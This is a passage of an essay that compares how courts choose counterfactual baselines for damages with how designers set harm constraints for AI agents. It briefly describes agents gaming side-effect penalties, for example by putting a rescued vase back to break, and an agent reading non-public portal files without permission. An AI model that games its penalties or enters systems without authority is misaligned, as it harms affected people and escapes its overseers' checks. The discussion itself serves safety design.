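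Under Lord Leggatt's test, a court would instead ask what would have happened if the council had done only the lightest pruning that satisfied its duty. If that would not have saved the house, its owner would recover nothing, although the heavier pruning the council would in fact have done would have saved it. On this point *Robbins* seems right, because the owner lost the benefit of that heavier pruning.

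The same question can help defendants. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), a compulsive gambler had asked a bookmaker to stop taking his telephone bets for a time, but it kept taking them. He could not recover his losses because he would have lost the money by gambling elsewhere. The bookmaker clearly should have refused the bets, and the claim depended on how the gambler would have reacted.

Teng uses a similar example to show why a court should not imagine such a claimant as someone who doesn't gamble. The court would then be measuring the effect of the gambling habit as well as the effect of the wrong. Keeping the habit in the comparison is uncomfortable when the duty existed to protect him from it, but one bookmaker's refusal could not keep him away from all the others.

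### The least the contract required

Contract cases often use the third answer. If a contract allows several ways of performing it, a court normally assumes that the defendant would have provided the least the contract allowed, which lawyers call the minimum performance rule. Lord Justice Scrutton gave the example of a lease for 7, 14 or 21 years that the landlord wrongfully ends after five. The tenant can recover for only two more years, because the landlord had a right to end the lease after seven, even if the landlord would probably have let it run for 14.

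Teng gives the example of a seller who must deliver 10, 20 or 30 kilograms of apples and has paid to have them all packed in 20-kilogram crates. The seller delivers none. Suppose the apples are worth £1 a kilogram more to the buyer than the contract price. The buyer has probably lost £20, since the seller would probably have delivered one crate, but the rule allows only £10. It bases damages on the smallest quantity the contract allowed, even though delivering 20 kilograms would have been easier than opening a crate to deliver 10.

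Lord Leggatt's smallest-change test usually gives the same result as the minimum performance rule, but not always. Suppose the seller may deliver either 10 or 20 kilograms and delivers 18. Under the smallest-change test, the buyer is two kilograms short, because 18 is closer to 20 than to 10. Under the minimum performance rule, the buyer has lost nothing, because the seller only had to deliver 10. If the seller delivered 15, which is equally close to 10 and 20, a court could not use Lord Leggatt's test to choose between them.

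Defenders of the minimum performance rule argue that the seller never promised more than 10 kilograms, so a court should not make them pay for more. Michael Pratt answers that this confuses the scope of a promise with the remedy for breaking it. A court can accept that the seller had to deliver only 10 and still find that the buyer would have received 20 if the seller had not breached. This doesn't give the buyer a right to 20, since a seller who had delivered 10 would owe nothing.

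Courts also apply the minimum-performance rule unevenly. In *Durham Tees Valley Airport v bmibaby* (2010), an airline had agreed to operate two aircraft from an airport for ten years, but the contract did not fix the number of flights or passengers. The Court of Appeal treated this as a single duty with uncertain content, not a choice between separate duties, and asked what the airline would have done. Under that distinction, a promise to deliver "10, 20 or 30 kilograms" might lead to different damages from a promise to deliver "between 10 and 30 kilograms". Teng suggests that courts should presume minimum performance but let either side prove that the defendant would have performed differently.

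### Changing the contract or the law

*British Gas v Shell* (2020) shows how much the measured loss can depend on what the wrongdoer would have done instead. Shell had to deliver gas and keep a reserve, and the contract let it reduce the required reserve. British Gas had to take, or at least pay for, a daily quantity that depended on the required reserve. Shell breached the contract because it could not keep the full reserve, but it did not reduce the requirement. British Gas therefore went on buying the larger quantity at a fixed price far above the market price.

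| Comparison world | What British Gas buys | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shell reduces the required reserve | Less from Shell, and the rest at the lower market price | £61 million |
| Shell keeps the full reserve | The same gas at the same price | None |

The Court of Appeal chose the second row. Lord Justice Males reasoned that Shell had no obligation to reduce the requirement and had not done so. Teng objects that neither point rules out the first row. A defendant may do things they have no obligation to do, and every comparison world contains events that didn't happen. The second row also assumes something that Shell could not have done.

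A better defence is that people pay for a promise partly so that the other side bears the risk of being unable to keep it. The court in *Robinson v Harman* relied on the same idea when it valued a lease that Harman had no power to grant alone. But the idea increased the award to the victim of the breach in *Robinson* and left the victim with nothing in *British Gas*.

In *Berry v CCL* (2020), the High Court of Australia held that a company which had used fraud to end a contract could try to prove that it would otherwise have ended the contract lawfully. This may be hard to prove for a company that chose fraud when it had a lawful option. Teng considers the decision inconsistent with *British Gas* because he sees no relevant difference between ending a contract and varying it.

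Asking whom the power would have helped may make the two results easier to reconcile. The company in *Berry* wanted credit for a power it would have used in its own interest. British Gas wanted the court to assume that Shell would have used its power in a way that saved British Gas £61 million. The minimum performance rule rests on a similar distinction, since a landlord can rely on the right to end a lease early but a tenant cannot rely on the landlord's likely willingness to continue. This explanation is incomplete, however, because English courts have also refused to let defendants rely on variations that would have reduced their liability.

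Governments can make a more powerful version of the argument. In *Hemmati* (2019), the Home Secretary had unlawfully detained several people and argued that, if the illegality had been known, the law would have been changed to allow their detention, but the UK Supreme Court rejected this. *Lumba* was different because the government needed only to apply existing law.

Teng compares the government's argument in *Hemmati*, that it would otherwise have changed the law, to a chess player changing the rules after reaching a losing position. The argument would also give lawmakers a defence that nobody else has. He notes a narrower objection that the government's comparison world depended on hindsight, since officials would have had to discover the illegality before committing the wrong. That objection doesn't apply if an official considers passing a new regulation as a precaution, decides not to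 bother and then detains someone unlawfully. In that case, the official might well otherwise have changed the law, and a court needs the fairness argument to exclude that possibility.

### Whether evidence can settle the question

In *What Would the Defendant Have Done but for the Wrong?* (2020), Pratt argued that when courts ask which lawful course the defendant would have taken instead, "no amount of evidence about the actual world" can determine the answer, because in the actual world the defendant broke their duty. A court should therefore choose a course by applying a legal principle, which Pratt described as a correction to history.

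Teng answers, as he does about disputed conversations, that courts need only probabilities. He adds that even if every event had a fixed cause, no judge could know enough to work out the result for certain.

*Robbins* supports Teng, because years of heavy pruning are good evidence of how the council would have pruned again. Pratt's argument is stronger when the defendant never intended to comply. A seller who decided to keep all the apples may never have planned how many to deliver. The crates are still evidence, but without them the court would need a default rule, and Pratt's legal principle and Teng's presumption would then serve much the same purpose. Pratt and Teng disagree mainly about whether good evidence should displace the default.

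### One rule with exceptions

Teng argues more broadly that courts have one rule, to ask what would have happened without the wrong, and several exceptions. He defends the rule because it stays closest to the truth, isolates the effect of the wrong and does not automatically favour one side. He thinks a court that departs from it should say so and give its reasons. He finds the reasons for excluding other people's wrongs and changes in the law more persuasive than those for the minimum performance rule.

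Fell and Field had already rejected this way of describing the law, because they think the supposed exceptions explain the results better than the rule does. In their view, courts rarely, if ever, compensate a claimant's actual loss. Every wrong has coincidental effects, good and bad, on the rest of a person's life, and courts ignore nearly all of them.

They also argue that routine awards rest on hidden decisions about which losses deserve compensation. In *Amaca v Latz* (2018), a retired Australian man with mesothelioma was going to die about 16 years early because Amaca, a maker of asbestos products, had been negligent. Without the wrong, he would have received a superannuation pension and a state age pension for those years. The High Court of Australia let him recover only the superannuation pension, because it was connected with his earning capacity. In *Sharman v Evans* (1977), the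 same court largely limited a paralysed woman to the cost of hospital care, because care at home cost much more and the judges did not think the benefits justified it.

Fell and Field are right that a comparison alone does not decide these claims. But in *Latz* everyone could agree on what would have happened, and the dispute was about which lost payments counted, which in Teng's terms is a question of currency. Most of Fell and Field's examples therefore don't show that courts use the wrong comparison world. Their account is also of little help to a court in a case like *Robbins*, where the judges had to decide how heavily the council would have pruned its trees.

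Teng's account fits the tort cases better than the contract cases. *Robbins*, *Calvert* and *Jobling* all depended on what would have happened, and courts can give a specific reason for the different result in *Hemmati*. In contract, Baron Parke asked where Robinson would have been if Harman had performed, not what Harman would have done. *British Gas* follows the same approach, and the minimum performance rule goes back to at least 1848, the year of *Robinson*. The ordinary baseline in contract seems to be what the claimant was entitled to receive, and a decision such as *Durham*, where the court looked at what the defendant would actually have provided, is closer to the exception.

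## What the legal rules suggest for harm constraints on AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending emails, paying bills or deleting files. Its designers may add a harm constraint, a rule that bars or penalises actions that leave someone worse off than a stated baseline. To set that baseline, they have to decide, as the judges did in *Robbins* and *British Gas*, what to assume would have happened instead of the action. Unlike a court, which decides this after hearing about one event, designers have to decide before the agent has done anything.

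### Penalties for side effects

Some agents learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, such an agent may break a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

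The number β sets how much side effects matter. One of the paper's measures of distance is the number of situations the agent can no longer bring about, so breaking a hundred vases counts for more than breaking one. The paper tests three baselines in simple simulated worlds.

| Baseline | The actual state is compared with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Taking a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
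| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Saving a vase from the end of a belt, collecting the reward, then putting it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

Using the starting state as the baseline is like measuring loss from the position before the wrong, and it has the same weakness. It counts changes that would have happened anyway against the agent, so the agent tries to prevent them.

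Stepwise inaction has problems too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. They also discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for opening the door, but closing it does not reduce the penalty. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that encourages the agent to close the door but not to put the other vase back on the belt.

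### Two definitions of harm

A side-effect penalty measures changes to the world, whether or not they hurt anyone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm to a person instead. They compare the agent's action with a default action:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U the value of an outcome to the person. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have produced. For each possible y*, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been worse off, and multiplies it by the probability of y* given what actually happened. The harm is the sum over every y*.

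Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Survival counts as 1, death as 0, and the default action is no treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefit: patient lives but would have died untreated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
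| Harm: patient dies but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Benefit less harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ × harm from the value of the outcome, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The 0.1 figure assumes that the patients whom treatment 2 killed were as likely as anyone else to survive without it. The harm is zero if all of them would have died anyway, and 0.2 if all of them would have lived. Survival rates alone cannot determine the harm, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

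The default action could be something other than doing nothing, such as giving a placebo or the usual treatment, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it. In their example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is to keep them, she has not harmed him. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so she has harmed him.

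Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes a worse outcome than some alternative would have. When testing for causation, they may hold other facts as they actually were. They also define a stricter kind of harm, which requires that the alternative would not in fact have turned out even worse.

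One objection to Richens and colleagues' account is that it would find no harm when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, because the doctor took the default action. The patient has plainly been harmed. But zero harm is the right answer for a court deciding liability, because a careful doctor has committed no wrong.

### Defaults that move and defaults that stay fixed

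Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found that comparing treatments two at a time can produce a circular ranking. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes, with rank |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
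| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A clinic that switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore end up with weak antibiotics, which leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment. All three options have the same average rank, 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare averages, which cannot produce a cycle like this.

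The circle depends on counting patients regardless of how much each one gains or loses, and on changing the baseline after every switch. With one fixed default, the harm-penalised score gives each option a single number, so the options cannot form a circle. The choice of default can still change which option ranks highest.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) compares the action taken at each step of a longer process with a reference action. In one example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of those choices leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Choosing medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful choices to a quarter.

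To calculate a harm rate, Li and colleagues must assume how strongly a patient's results under the two treatments would be correlated. Suppose a treatment scores one point better than the reference on average, and results under each have a standard deviation of one point. If the two results are uncorrelated, their formula for normally distributed outcomes gives a harm rate of 24 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5 it gives 16 per cent, and at 0.9 it gives 1 per cent. The correlation cannot be estimated from the data, so they recommend trying a range of values.

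A third approach fixes the default by contract. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent pay a toll before any action with outside consequences:

toll = risk if the agent takes the action − risk if it takes the safe default

The safe default is the least committing action that serves the same purpose. For example, the agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, or prepares a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The operator cannot change the default after seeing the toll. A negative toll counts as zero.

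Each agent has a budget. Suppose it is 100 and a cautious estimate puts the toll for the first action at 30. The agent may go ahead and has 70 left. If the estimate for the next action is 80, the system blocks it, replaces it with the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that the total toll for completed actions stays within the budget, provided the cautious estimates are high enough. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

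### Law as a guide for AI systems

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues for using law mainly because of its public legitimacy. Companies mostly write the rules for their own AI systems, often with little outside scrutiny, whereas democratic law ideally comes from open and accountable institutions. The paper suggests that AI systems could follow the content of legal rules, use legal methods of interpretation and borrow legal structures for problems of trust. For example, a system selling a product would avoid fraudulent claims whether or not fraud law applied to software.

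Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound" that other approaches should add to, which seems especially sensible for the law of damages. The man on the pier owes nothing for letting a stranger drown, but few people would want an AI agent to do the same. The rule also varies by country, and German criminal law would require him to help. Kolt and colleagues note that designers could look to the law of the place where the system operates, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects are.

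The cases compared here concern people, companies and public bodies, so the design choices drawn from them are inferences and not legal rules for AI agents.

### Duty and authority first

A court asks whether the defendant broke a duty before it measures any loss. Suppose an agent buys its user the last cheap seat on a train, and the next traveller has to pay £40 more. If harm is measured against a default action of doing nothing, the agent has harmed that traveller by £40. The law would treat this as ordinary competition, as it does when a new shop puts the widow's shop out of business.

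This suggests checking whether the agent is allowed to take an action before calculating the harm. The check would also prevent an agent from justifying a forbidden action by estimating that it would do little damage. In the golf club example, the choice of default already covers part of this check. Alice's default changes because a shop owes a paying customer his clubs. A separate check would make that judgment easier to see and dispute.

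Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, offers a model for constraints on AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail. That person may choose any courier they reasonably think the instruction allows. If the limit was $100 and they spend $150, they may have to pay the extra $50 themselves. The person giving the instructions also cannot authorise them to break the law.

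The drawback is that an agent needs to know many rules before it can apply this check. Side-effect penalties were attractive partly because designers did not have to list everything the agent must avoid.

### A file that would have gone anyway

Suppose an agent tidying a shared server wrongly deletes a file at noon. The file is worth £200 to its owner, including £10 for its use that afternoon. In one version, another company's program would otherwise have wrongly deleted it at midnight. In the other, the old disk holding it would have failed at midnight through nobody's fault.

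| Baseline | Harm if the other program was coming | Harm if the disk was failing |
|---|---|---|
| The state before the deletion | £200 | £200 |
| The agent does nothing | £10 | £10 |
| The agent does nothing and nobody else commits a later wrong | £200 | £10 |

The last row combines *Baker v Willoughby*, where the later event was a crime, with *Jobling*, where it was an illness. An English court might award £200 in both versions if it treated the file like a damaged car and fixed the loss at noon. The order of the wrongs matters, because if the other program had already ruined the file by noon, the agent's deletion would cause the owner no loss, as with the second driver to hit the Rolls-Royce.

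Richens and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if Alice had done nothing shows no harm, so they calculate the direct harm, which leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve does. In the first version of the file example, the direct harm is £200. Beckers and colleagues would also find harm, by holding fixed the fact that the other program did not delete the file.

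But a designer could use either method to hold fixed the fact that the disk did not destroy the file, and would then find harm in the second version too. Nothing in the mathematics separates a theft from a worn-out disk. The legal rule treats them differently so that two wrongdoers cannot both escape liability by blaming each other. That reason may matter more for software than for people. If two copies of an agent are both about to delete the file, each can correctly predict that the file will disappear anyway, so neither counts as causing harm under a do-nothing baseline.

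If the rule had no exceptions, it would discourage agents from taking useful protective action. Suppose an attacker is about to wipe a server, and an agent takes the server offline for an hour, which costs its users £50. If the comparison leaves out the attack, the agent is counted as causing £50 of harm and preventing none.

Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They use the direct harm for the theft and the overall harm for the shooting, because Alice shot the captive in order to prevent the torture. Kamm's limit on credit for the taxi crash is similar. An AI agent could likewise count a wrong that someone else is expected to commit only if the agent acts in order to prevent that wrong and has authority to do so.

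It may be hard to check why an agent acted. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) reports a proof that nobody can work out from behaviour alone how harmful an AI system believes its own decisions are. One partial remedy would be to make the agent record the threat it is responding to before it acts, so that a person can later check whether the threat existed.

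### Setting benefits against harms

With λ at 1, the harm-penalised score lets an agent do an extra £100 of harm if it also produces more than £200 of extra benefit. The formula concerns one person, but if a designer adds up several people's scores, a large gain to one of them can outweigh the harm to another.

When measuring loss, a court normally subtracts only the claimant's own gains, and not all of those. For an agent, this suggests subtracting a benefit only if it goes to the person harmed, comes from the same action and serves the same interest. An agent that deletes a woman's family photographs could not then offset the loss by having made her laptop faster, just as an injured miner's loss is not reduced because he can now sit in the sun. Chen's rule that a negative toll counts as zero similarly prevents an agent from using earlier safety improvements to offset a later risky action.

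An agent should, however, get credit for repairing its own harm. The law does not compensate people for losses they avoided, and an agent that closes the front door before the vase falls has prevented the loss it was about to cause.

The contract baseline may help with the vase on the conveyor belt. If the comparison world is one in which the agent did its task properly, the vase is safe on the floor, and putting it back on the belt counts as harm. In the shopping task, proper performance includes closing the door. This baseline would give the answers Lindner and colleagues wanted in both examples. But somebody would have to say what proper performance includes, and an incomplete description of the task led to the side effects originally.

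### Tasks that the agent has taken on

When the default action is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing can never cause harm. For an agent with no connection to the danger, this matches how the common law treats strangers. This default works badly once people depend on the agent.

Suppose an employee used to check a company's backups every night, and an AI agent takes over the job. Six weeks later the backups fail. The agent detects the failure but sends no warning, and the company loses its records.

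| Compared with | Is the company worse off? |
|---|---|
| The agent doing nothing that night | No |
| The agent never taking on the job | Yes, because the employee would have noticed |
| The agent doing the job carefully | Yes |

The second row uses the comparison in *Tindall*, where the police arrived and the man warning drivers left. It depends on someone having done the job before. If nobody had checked the backups before the agent came, the answer would be no, as it was for the owner of the burning chapel. The third row doesn't depend on anyone having done the job before, and it is closer to contract law and to the American rule for people who take charge of someone helpless.

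A designer could therefore change the default when the agent accepts a task, from doing nothing to careful performance or a safe handover. For the backup agent, that means telling a person that it has stopped checking, and for the agent on the motorway, it means pulling over.

Evidence also suggests that some language models favour inaction even without such a constraint. In *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered yes-or-no questions about 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers no both times has let the deer live in one version and die in the other, so it seems to favour inaction itself rather than either outcome, a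 tendency psychologists call omission bias.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4o mini chose inaction in both versions of 45 per cent of the dilemmas, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6 per cent. But Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions 23 per cent of the time, which is also inconsistent. Prompts that made models consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes increased the bias towards action.

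These rates probably overstate how common the bias is. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate was about 30 per cent on those dilemmas, compared with 17 per cent on a random sample. Several of the models are also small or old, and answering a question about a deer differs from running a company's backups. Still, a designer who combines such a model with a do-nothing default should expect too little action, because the constraint would never penalise the agent for staying silent.

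### Access that costs nobody anything

Suppose an agent collecting statistics for a user gets into non-public files on a government health portal and reads them, but changes nothing and passes nothing on. Nobody is worse off than if it had stayed out, so Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm unless the affected person's preferences include keeping the files private. Chen's toll might not apply either, because it covers actions that change things such as databases, payments or security permissions, and reading a file may change none of them.

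A trespass claim does not require a loss, as the Jacques' case shows. Data cases are less uniform, because the phone-hacking victims succeeded but the claim against Google failed.

These cases suggest a separate rule requiring permission to enter, regardless of the calculated harm. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a harm penalty protects the portal with a liability rule, so an agent incurs no penalty for entering when the expected loss is zero. A property rule, which requires consent first, suits the portal better because an agent that finds a file closed to it can normally stop and ask.

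Acting without permission should still count as a breach, even if the portal's managers would have agreed had the agent asked. In *Lumba*, the prisoners received only £1 in damages because they would have been lawfully detained anyway, but their detention was still a wrong. A designer could likewise record the breach but respond less severely because permission was likely.

### From damages to constraints

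Courts award damages in money after the event, usually between two parties, whereas a harm constraint has to work before anyone knows what will happen.

The civil standard of proof transfers badly to constraints on AI agents. Suppose a command has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a database worth £5,000. A constraint that applied only when harm was more likely than not would ignore this risk. Yet if 1,000 agents each run the command on a different database, they will destroy about 100 databases, a loss of £500,000. Courts value future losses in proportion to their probability, which is a better model here because it counts an expected harm of £500 each time the command is run. Even this average may give too little weight to rare disasters, and Chen's preferred measure of risk gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

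A court can also hear evidence about a particular claimant, such as what Mr Perry could still do with his hands. An agent choosing a treatment may have only population statistics, which show only that the harm of treatment 2 is between zero and 0.2. A cautious designer could use 0.2, but Lindner and colleagues warn that in an environment sensitive to small changes, a strong penalty can stop an agent from doing anything, while a weak one may fail to prevent serious side effects.

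Damages work partly because people do not want to pay them. Riedl and Desai point out that a software agent, unlike a human one, faces no financial or criminal penalty. Any charge for harm therefore has to fall on the operator, and it changes the agent's behaviour only if the operator or the software responds to it. Money also cannot undo a death or the release of a secret, so a designer has more reason to block actions that risk such harms, or to require a person's approval for them, than to set a price on them.

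The remaining difference is who gets to argue about the baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence. This injures its driver, Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries if the car had done nothing. If those were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered round the obstacle. If he is right and the alert counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

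In court, Bob could give evidence about the third option, but when the car chooses, it can use only the options and the default that its designers gave it. Chen's contract stops an operator from choosing a convenient default afterwards, but a pedestrian or another driver is not a party to it. Designers could publish their defaults and let outsiders challenge them before the agent goes into use, which would give those people some of the say a claimant has in court.
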